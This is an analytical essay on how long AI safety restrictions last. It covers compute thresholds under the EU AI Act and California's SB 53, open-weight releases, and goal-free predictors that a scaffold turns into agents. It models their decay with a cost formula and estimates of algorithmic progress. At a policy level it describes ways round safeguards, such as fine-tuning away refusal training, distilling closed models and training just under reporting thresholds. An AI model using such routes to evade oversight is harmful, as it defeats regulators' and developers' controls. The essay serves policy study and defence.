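# How fast AI safety restrictions erode: compute thresholds, open weights and agent scaffolding

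## Three kinds of restriction and how to measure their decay

Many proposals for preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe rely on restrictions, which are rules or design choices meant to keep a system from being able to do great harm, being used to do it, or being disposed to do it. Governments can attach legal duties to any model whose training took more than a set amount of computing. Developers can keep a model on their own servers and control who uses it and for what. Some researchers want to build systems that answer questions but have no goals.

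None of these restrictions lasts forever. Computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, so a model that once took a giant budget later takes a modest one. People publish or steal a model's weights, or take a system that only answers questions and write software that acts on the answers. So it matters how long a restriction will hold, and against whom. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the practical reason: society has to prepare its defences after a leading developer discovers a harmful capability and before that capability reaches people who would abuse it.

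### Models, weights and scaffolds

Current AI models are neural networks, which are webs of simple processing units. A model's weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training runs the model through a huge number of examples and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce its errors. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers). According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

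Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. Developers do this to make a model helpful and to make it refuse dangerous requests. Anyone else with the weights can also do it, including to undo the refusals.

This is why it matters who holds a model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service, where it can filter and log requests and cut off customers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and run it on their own hardware with nobody monitoring its use.

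A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. Programmers often build a scaffold around it, which is software that feeds the model tasks, gives it tools and memory, and calls it repeatedly. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, defines the scaffold as every part of the system that is fixed code rather than model output, from the standing instructions at the top of every request to the routine that carries out the model's tool calls. An agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and today's AI agents are typically a model plus a scaffold. A non-agentic predictor only estimates what is true or likely, and has no preferences about outcomes.

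### What a catastrophe needs

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, claim that an AI system poses the dangers they describe, chiefly an irreversible loss of human control, only if it combines intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the things the system can do to affect the world. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on anything. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program has it because it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained only to fit its data does not, though it acquires something like a preference if its maker gives one category double weight.

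If a catastrophe needs all three properties, removing any one should prevent it, and the paper says that removing one would be "sufficient to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". It supports this with definitions and examples rather than experiments. *The Scientist AI*, a later overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues that Yoshua Bengio also co-wrote, makes the weaker claim that removing one property "substantially reduces" the risks.

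The weaker wording is easier to defend because all three properties come in degrees, and it is hard to see how any of them could drop to zero in a system that people would want to use. Even a model confined to a sealed computer can influence the operators who read its output, according to the 2025 paper. The paper's proposal reduces two of the properties to provide redundancy.

The claim is also narrower than "catastrophe" suggests, because it concerns only a machine that slips out of control. A system without goals offers little protection against people who want to use it for harm. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon, for example, can carry out the work themselves and needs the machine only for its intelligence. Bengio and colleagues list weapon design and mass propaganda among the ways a user could abuse the predictor they propose.

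With those limits the framework is still a good way to sort restrictions, because each kind takes away something different.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or limits apply to a model. It targets intelligence by using compute as a proxy, assuming that models trained with more compute can do more. The proxy is decent for general-purpose models but poor for specialised ones. Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. They think such biological design tools could matter a good deal for bioweapons.

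Limits on access and deployment restrict affordances. The developer keeps the weights closed, screens customers, or denies the model an internet connection. Screening customers restricts people rather than the model, but both kinds of limit depend on the developer controlling every copy of the model.

A non-agentic design restricts an AI system's goals. One example is the Scientist AI, a predictor that Bengio's group is developing. It answers questions with probabilities, and its training is meant to leave it indifferent to the consequences of its answers.

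### What it means for a restriction to fail

A compute threshold fails when a dangerous model is trained with less compute than the threshold. This can happen even if every developer obeys the law, because better training methods can let one developer match the capability of larger, reported models with a run too small to report.

An access limit fails when a copy of the model runs outside the developer's controls, whether the developer published the weights, an employee leaked them or an intruder took them.

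A non-agentic design fails when someone supplies the missing goal. A program that only rates chess moves is not trying to win, but if a person plays its top-rated move every turn, the two together act as a chess player. Bengio and colleagues describe the general method, which is to ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, have a scaffold carry out the answer, feed back what happened, and ask again. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access to such a system will therefore need to be restricted and regulated. The goal-free design can hold up against someone who wants an agent only about as long as the limits on access do.

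### The cost of the cheapest way past

These failures look very different, but they can all be measured in money. Any restriction has a cheapest way past it, which might be a training run below the threshold, a burglary, a download followed by some fine-tuning, or a few days of a programmer's time. The restriction no longer stops an actor who can afford it.

Let C be the cost of the cheapest way past today, g the factor by which that cost falls each year, and B the budget of the actor one is worried about. After t years the cost is C divided by g^t. Setting that equal to B and solving for t gives

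t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This t is the restriction's working life: the time from adopting it until the actor of concern can afford the cheapest way past it.

In an invented example, getting past a restriction costs $100 million today, the cost falls sixfold each year, and the actor has $1 million. The cost must fall by a factor of 100 to reach the actor's budget, so the restriction's working life is ln(100)/ln(6) = 4.61/1.79, or about 2.6 years. The cost is $16.7 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and under $0.5 million after three, so it drops below the actor's budget during the third year.

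Because of the logarithms, some errors matter more than others. Getting C wrong by a factor of ten changes the answer by only 1.3 years. If the cost falls threefold a year rather than sixfold, the working life increases to 4.2 years. The rate of decline may therefore need a more careful estimate than today's cost, for which a rough guess is often enough.

When someone gets past a restriction by training their own model, g has two parts that multiply. Pilz and colleagues distinguish hardware that delivers more operations per dollar from algorithms that need fewer operations for the same performance. Their example of the combined effect is an image classifier of fixed accuracy, which cost over 1,000 dollars to train in 2017 and 5 dollars in 2021, a fall of roughly 3.8-fold a year. This figure is old and comes from a small task, so it serves here only to illustrate what sort of number g is.

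Their paper also contains the idea behind the formula, though without the dates. A large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, and as training gets cheaper they reach a given capability one after another. For simplicity, the model assumes that budgets stay constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains and actors use only what they train themselves. The paper later relaxes all of these assumptions, each of which affects the working life.

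Budgets grow. If the actor's budget rises by a factor of h each year, the denominator becomes ln(g) + ln(h). In the invented case, a budget that doubles every two years cuts the working life from 2.6 years to about 2.2. Efficiency gains also reach some developers later than others. Leading developers now keep many of their methods secret, which slows the decline for outsiders until the methods get out. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that a theft or leak of such methods could give an adversary years of progress at once, and that a casual conversation can be enough to leak one.

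The assumption that everyone trains their own models is the one that fails most spectacularly.

### Gradual, sudden, or never there

A compute threshold normally decays gradually because the cost of a dangerous model falls each year. The formula therefore applies directly, and a regulator can estimate when to review the rule.

An access limit can disappear overnight. While the weights are closed, an outsider has to steal them or train an equivalent model. Once they are public, anyone with a suitable computer can download and run them. The formula cannot predict when this will happen, because it depends on someone releasing or stealing the weights rather than on a trend. The developer cannot undo it either. Bengio and colleagues note in the safety report that hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but determined users can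 still find copies stored or posted elsewhere.

Weights usually leave a developer's control through deliberate release, although theft gets a lot of attention. According to the same report, no publicly confirmed case of stolen weights was known as of December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Even if one developer guards its weights perfectly, a competitor may release the weights of a similarly capable model within a year or so.

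Some restrictions have no decay to measure because they were cheap to undo from the start. In the formula, C is already below B, so the logarithm is negative and the working life is zero. Refusal training on an open-weight model comes close to this for anyone able to fine-tune it. A goal-free predictor may also come close for someone who has the weights and some skill with scaffolds. Such measures can still stop people who never try to get around them, and they can prevent accidents. But giving them an expiry date would be a mistake, because it would imply that they had held off a determined opponent until then.

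The kind of restriction only loosely predicts how it will decay. A compute threshold can fail suddenly if a developer meets every legal duty for a large model and then publishes the weights. An access limit can also erode slowly through distillation, the practice of training a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation works even when the stronger model is closed, and according to the safety report, some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Any estimate of a restriction's working life has to start with a list of the ways around it, because the formula holds only if C really is the cheapest.

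### Whose budget

The formula's result depends on B, and plausible values of B differ enormously. RAND's scale of attackers, for example, runs from an amateur spending up to 1,000 dollars to a top-priority operation by a leading state spending up to 1 billion. Those sums are budgets for breaking into an organisation, not for training models, so the table below uses only the amounts, applying them to the invented restriction that costs 100 million dollars to get past today. The slower column assumes that this cost falls threefold each year, which is about the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for algorithmic gains alone in language models from 2012 to 2023.

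| Actor on RAND's scale | Budget | Working life, cost falling sixfold a year | Working life, cost falling threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | $1,000 | 6.4 years | 10.5 years |
| Lone professional hacker | $10,000 | 5.1 years | 8.4 years |
| Criminal syndicate | $1 million | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| Typical operation by a leading state-backed group | $10 million | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
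| Top-priority state operation | $1 billion | none | none |

The same rule therefore never restricts the richest actor but delays the poorest by six to ten years. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the rule is worth having, because one is thinking of a foreign government and the other of a lone fanatic.

Pilz and colleagues stress that a large training run is a hard engineering problem, so compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model. C therefore has to include the people needed to run it. An actor that can afford to do something may also choose not to. Once a restriction's working life ends, it depends on the actor's lack of interest, which may last a long time or no time at all.

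For accidents, the relevant actor is the developer, which may not want to get past its own safeguards, so the budget hardly matters. A careful laboratory could run a goal-free predictor for years without anyone turning it into an agent, provided the design works as intended. Bengio and colleagues present the Scientist AI, a predictor of this kind, mainly as a guard against accidental loss of control. They leave deliberate misuse to further technical guardrails, security around the system and the law.

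## Measuring how fast training gets more efficient

When the cheapest way past a restriction is to train an equivalent model, most of g, the yearly fall in cost, comes from algorithmic progress, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Cheaper hardware adds a little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) puts the growth in computing per dollar at around 1.3-fold a year, so if algorithmic progress is threefold, the dollar cost falls about fourfold.

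Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from about threefold a year to almost sixtyfold. In the invented example above, a threefold fall each year gave a working life of 4.2 years. A sixteenfold fall would give 1.7 years, and a sixtyfold fall would give 1.1. Some of the spread in estimates comes from limited data, but a lot of it comes from people measuring different things under the same name.

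### Fitting loss against compute and date

The oldest of the three main methods uses a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Researchers record the loss, training compute and date of many models from different years, then fit an equation for how loss falls with compute and with time. If a 2022 model uses a ninth of the compute of a 2020 model to reach the same loss, algorithms improved threefold a year between them. Researchers can use the equation to make this comparison across all the models at once, including pairs with different losses, because it also estimates how much loss falls with extra compute.

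*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, measured efficiency gains across hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. According to a summary in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the study found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every eight months, a 2.83-fold gain per year, and that the total gain was about 22,000-fold. At that rate, a 22,000-fold gain would take a little under ten years, not the eleven years studied. The "threefold a year" figure that people still quote comes from the 2024 study. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study for a range of two- to sixfold a year.

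The main weakness is that newer models usually had both more compute and better algorithms, so the equation can't easily separate their effects on the loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could shrink the total gain about tenfold. Spread over a decade, that would lower the yearly factor only from 2.8 to about 2.2.

The data's age is a bigger problem. The data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have done much of their work to improve models after the pretraining stage.

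### Placing models on one capability scale

Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, are a better guide, but each one is useful for only a year or two because earlier models score near zero on it and later ones score near 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by joining many benchmarks together. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and assume that

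score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1 and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models link their tests. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, up to the autumn of 2025. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

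The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k ln(F) + b

The slope k is how much capability C rises per unit increase in ln(F), and b now stands for the quality of the algorithms, not a benchmark. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with ln(F) lower by Δb/k, so the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimate k by comparing large and small models from the same family, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. This gives k = 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

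The least certain part of the estimate is k, which comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first Llama family gives fivefold progress a year, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Including statistical error, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues can't explain why Llama 3.1 is so different. When they estimate k from every model with known compute, the result drops to 2.7-fold, though this method is biased downwards because it attributes some of the gains from better algorithms to compute. A plain regression of capability on compute and date gives twentyfold. Sixfold is a reasonable middle value, but the same dataset can also give about threefold or twentyfold.

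### Following the cheapest model at each level

The simplest method does not require k. It starts with the first model to reach a chosen capability level, then adds each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through these models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell.

Ho and colleagues tried this in an appendix, using ten overlapping bands of capability. The yearly factor ranged from 2 to 400, with a median of about ten, and they trust this result less than their main estimate. They also describe how comparing two models released close together can give a misleading rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction were counted as one month of algorithmic progress, the yearly factor would be 5^12, or more than 200 million.

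A larger version of the exercise, in December 2025, combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. It covered models from March 2023 to September 2025. The training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell 16-fold a year by the median across levels and 57-fold by a weighted average, the source of the "16 to 60" in current arguments. Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

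A spread that wide is a reason to doubt the average. Most of the higher levels have less than a year of data, so one unusual model can change the slope of the whole trend line. The three levels with more than two years of data give yearly factors of about 9, 11 and 16. The factor of 9 is probably the most trustworthy. It is for an index score of 20, and GPT-4, which scored 21.5, may well have been the first model to reach that level. GPT-4 is also the starting point for the two lower scores, but only because the data leave out weaker models that came before it, which makes the starting compute look too high.

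Critics say the highest figures are inflated by a few wasteful models, mainly Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have used vast compute to compensate for weaker methods. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the final training run of Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.8 million hours of processor time, while DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model released five months later, took 2.8 million hours on less powerful chips. Measuring progress from Llama 3.1 attributes this elevenfold gap to five months of progress, though much of it may come from differences between the two companies.

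This is a fair point about the method, but it explains less than expected. Leaving out both models lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stays at 16-fold.

The faster rate can also be defended in principle, because it does apply to developers catching up with Grok 3. If the first model with a dangerous capability was trained wastefully, others will soon match it with far less compute, and it makes no difference to the public whether they saved compute through new ideas or by avoiding the first developer's mistakes. The critics accept this but want separate figures for catching up with wasteful models and with efficient ones. That seems right, and anyone estimating how long a threshold will last should check how efficiently the leading model was trained before choosing a rate.

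Other biases are harder to remove. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of tuning and found that models scored only slightly higher on benchmarks that leading laboratories publicise than on others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Recent models also shift some of the computing from training to use. About seven and a half months after Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the company's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed it with an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a 47-fold gain in training efficiency per year. But Qwen3-30B-A3B is a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers. It used about seven times as much text on the Artificial Analysis tests and cost roughly ten times as much to run. The extra expense hardly matters to an attacker who needs a dangerous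 answer once, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to run thousands of copies.

The two sides of this dispute differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. For the following year, a defender of the high figures forecast a twentyfold fall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, and a leading critic forecast a fall of about thirteenfold.

### What counts as progress

These methods measure different quantities and use different data. Algorithmic progress at the frontier is how much further the best developers can get with the same compute because their methods improved. It's hard to observe because that requires knowing how an old method would have performed at a scale nobody tried. The catch-up rate is how fast compute falls among the later models that match an earlier one using the least compute. Anyone with scores, dates and compute estimates can measure it.

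Catching up should usually be faster because followers know the goal is reachable, can copy published methods, and can learn from the leader's outputs. The catch-up rate is normally the relevant one for a compute threshold.

Estimates also differ in whether they cover pretraining alone or all of training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run. If that gain arrived over two years, it multiplied progress by about three each year. Combined with a threefold trend in pretraining, it would give roughly ninefold progress a year, close to the longest series above. The arithmetic is rough and the match may be luck, but it suggests that the old threefold figure and the newer tenfold ones need not contradict each other. Developers can switch to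 reasoning models only once, which is a reason not to extend tenfold progress far into the future.

Distillation is the hardest case to account for. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models from their main estimate because the compute for the final training run doesn't include what was used to train the teacher. Including these models changes the estimate only slightly, from sixfold to about fivefold, but companies rarely disclose which models they distilled. Even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model in its day, may have been distilled partly from GPT-4.5.

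Whether distillation should count depends on the rule being assessed. A reporting threshold still allows large models, so developers who follow can distill from them, and the compute this saves should count. Under a worldwide cap that nobody exceeds, there would be no models above the cap to learn from, so progress would have to come from better methods, better data and models under the cap. Using today's catch-up rate to predict how long such a cap would last would therefore probably underestimate it.

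### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a single factor that applies equally to small and very large training runs. Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to check this assumption, but Gundlach and colleagues tested it by training old and new designs.

They measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have raised performance by the same amount. They took a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped its components for older ones. Most of the improvements were worth less than a doubling of compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain from replacing an LSTM (an older design that reads text one word at a time) with the modern model, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying gains from separate papers therefore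 exaggerates progress.

Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy target loss to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets of about 10^22 FLOP, they estimate that the switch to Transformers made training 352 times more efficient. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data, contributes a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they include contributes 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes whose benefits depend on scale. The total accounts for a good part of the 22,000-fold gain from the 2024 study.

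Efficiency has improved much less for small training runs. At 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over the same period, less than the 32-fold they expect from ten years of better hardware. Josephson reports a similar pattern from tests on a scaled-down copy of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at every size gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, while the Transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

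The 2023 figures are uncertain because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so they extrapolate a trend across a roughly millionfold increase in compute. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

If the main result holds, even a perfectly measured rate can be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models in which nothing new is invented after the first. All of them use the same modern design, a Transformer with a mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each word. Measured against an LSTM, algorithmic efficiency appears to grow 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each size. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the gain is twofold at every size, so the growth rate is zero.

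This is a good reason to distrust the old threefold trend as a forecast, but a weaker objection to the newer estimates, which start in 2023, when nearly every leading model was already a Transformer. The best candidates for explaining those falls are training data, distillation and reasoning training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, makes this case. It estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, total perhaps tenfold, or about 30% a year. It attributes much of the rest to better data and to one-off engineering work that eventually reaches a limit. Its author admits having no experience training language models.

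The essay does offer a useful check using a small model. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The essay attributes sixfold of that to cheaper hardware, which leaves a hundredfold for everything else, or 1.9-fold a year. Progress at that scale has therefore been slower than threefold a year, even with much better data.

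### How much compute new ideas needed

If better algorithms make a compute threshold less effective, a government might also try to slow algorithmic progress by limiting the compute available for research. Whether this could work depends on how much compute researchers need to find improvements.

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, both open models with detailed documentation, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Many took very little. The experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics processors, less than half the compute later used to train AlphaFold. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute in total because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently. Testing some of these still required a lot of hardware at once.

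Barnett then found that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, would have blocked only about half of these innovations. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips probably won't slow it much in rival states. Josephson reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about export controls, arguing that the largest improvements take a lot of compute to discover and confirm.

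Barnett and Josephson are counting different things. Barnett's tally gives every innovation the same weight, while Josephson looks at the few that brought most of the gains, and half of the innovations could account for almost all of the progress or very little of it. The Transformer partly supports Barnett, since it was the most valuable innovation on the list and took among the least compute to try. The Chinchilla correction supports Josephson, since finding it took a series of very large training runs. Inventing a method on eight processors also doesn't show that it will still work at a million times the scale. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and much of this later testing, as well as anything developed secretly in closed laboratories. On the other hand, researchers under a compute cap would have used less, so the compute they did use is not the minimum they needed.

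Caps on compute may eventually become more effective. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks caps around that level could slow progress. Such caps would still be well below the compute used in a leading training run in 2025, so a government would be restricting research that uses far less compute than building a frontier model.

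### The falling price of using a model

News reports often confuse training efficiency with the price of running a finished model. Epoch AI's figures for that price have been especially prominent. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

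This number resembles the catch-up rates for training but doesn't confirm them, because the price of use also reflects competition, profit margins, investor subsidies and cheaper chips. The costs of training and use can even move in opposite directions, since a developer can spend more on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Hans Gundlach, found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark level fell five- to tenfold a year. When the study looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed hardware gains, it attributed about a threefold yearly fall to algorithms.

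Even the price trend depends on how price is defined. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 posted prices and adjusted it for the quality of the models on sale. Over 2025 and 2026, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, so they roughly halved each year. Some of the difference from Epoch's 13-fold figure is probably because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu's index reflects the market more broadly. The cost of a completed task stopped falling, because the amount of text reasoning models used grew faster than the price of text fell. Leaving out benchmarks with suspected leaks barely changed the ranking of models but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year. Training estimates face the same risk, since a capability scale can rank models correctly and still get the distances between them wrong.

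Roodman and Bye's most useful finding for a regulator may be that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors arrive. The training compute needed to reach a given level may follow a similar curve, because the first model to reach it often uses more compute than necessary and the easy efficiency gains come early. Nobody has enough data at high capability levels to show this, but this possibility is a reason to be careful with rates measured over a few months.

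### Which rate to use

For a compute threshold that leaves large training runs legal, a tenfold gain in training efficiency per year is a sensible central estimate for the first two years, though other questions call for other rates. It agrees with the median in the Rosetta Stone appendix and with the longest series of lowest-compute models. Any analysis that uses it should also give results for threefold and twentyfold, and lean towards twentyfold if the leading model was inefficient.

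| Question | Yearly factor to start from | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| When will someone match a known leading model with much less compute? | 10 (test 3 and 20) | Followers can use distillation, published methods and all later training |
| How long would a worldwide cap on training compute hold? | 3 to 6 | Nobody can learn from a model above the cap |
| How much do better methods help leading developers at fixed compute? | 3 to 6 | This concerns the frontier, not catching up |
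| How fast do very small training runs improve? | 2 or less | The largest past gains needed scale |
| How fast does it get cheaper to use a given capability? | 13 on average, falling to about 5 after two years | Prices include competition and hardware as well as algorithms |

The two ranges of 3 to 6 are judgements, not measurements, and the one for a worldwide cap is less certain because no such cap has ever existed. If the actor is limited by money rather than compute, the first four factors should be about 1.3 times higher because hardware gets cheaper. In forecasts beyond two years, a lower rate is easier to defend for the later years. If training efficiency improved tenfold every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would need only 10^21 after five years, well under a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. If it improved tenfold a year for two years and threefold a year for the next three,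 the model would need about 4 × 10^22.

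## Calculating when a compute threshold goes stale

A compute threshold fixes a number of operations in law, while the number needed for any given capability keeps falling. If you know the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, you can calculate when the two numbers will be equal with one line of algebra. Choosing the inputs is much harder, and there were two good tests of this in 2026.

### The lines in force

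The European Union's AI Act sets the lower of the two best-known compute thresholds. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The duties include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents to regulators.

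California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, must publish a short transparency report with each release and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

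Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The Act's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these large developers, so a smaller company that crosses the compute threshold has duties but can't be fined under the Act for ignoring them.

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as inspired by SB 53. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws in all three states cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Each state writes its own definitions, so a date calculated for California's 10^26 threshold applies in another state only if that state uses the same number and counts compute the same way.

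The EU and California compute thresholds determine which models regulators must be told about, but don't prohibit training any model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds this way, as a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, while updating them over time and combining them with other measures. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators say they want to track the frontier of AI without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also concede that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law. Here, a threshold is stale once someone can train a dangerous model without having to report it.

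### How long a margin lasts

Let R be the training compute that a dangerous capability needs on the day the law passes, and let C now stand for the threshold rather than a cost. If algorithmic progress is g a year, the capability needs R divided by g^t after t years. It reaches the line when that equals C, which gives

t = ln(R/C) / ln(g)

This is the working-life formula with operations in place of dollars. Cheaper chips no longer matter, because the law counts operations whatever they cost, so g is algorithmic progress alone. The actor's budget also drops out, which makes the date the same for everyone. But a run just under 10^26 FLOP is still far too expensive for most people, so a threshold can be stale for years before an amateur could take advantage of it.

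Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a capability currently takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so the margin R/C is 5. If the required compute falls by a factor of three each year, it will reach the threshold in ln(5)/ln(3) = 1.61/1.10, or about 1.5 years. The table gives the result for other margins and rates.

| Margin (R/C) | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold | Tenfold | Sixteenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
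| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years | 0.6 years |
| 20 | 2.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years |

Legislators are most likely to end up in the first row, because a natural way to choose a threshold is to set it at the compute used to train the largest models of the day. If those are the models that worry people, R equals C, the logarithm is zero, and the threshold starts to fail on the day it takes effect. The next developer to reach the same capability with slightly better methods will already be under it.

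When the margin is only five, a mistake about the starting compute requirement, R, is just as damaging as one about the rate of progress, g, whereas in the earlier hundredfold example the rate mattered more. If the capability needs 2.5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold lasts under five months at tenfold progress instead of more than eight. R is also very hard to know in advance, because nobody can measure it until someone has trained a model with the capability. Even then, the measurement is only an upper limit, since the first developer may have used more compute than necessary.

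The formula also assumes a smooth decline, but real declines come in steps. The drop from Grok 4 to GPT-5 that Ho and colleagues describe would have used up a fivefold margin in one release.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, fifteen months after the governor signed the bill. To stay above the threshold until that first review, a dangerous capability would have to start out needing about 4 times the threshold compute if progress is threefold a year, or about 18 times if it is tenfold. The department can only recommend a change, and legislators would have to pass it. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

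### When the line catches too much

If legislators choose a wider margin, the threshold takes longer to go stale, but the regulator has more paperwork. Every model trained with more than C but less than R lacks the capability in question, yet the regulator still has to deal with it.

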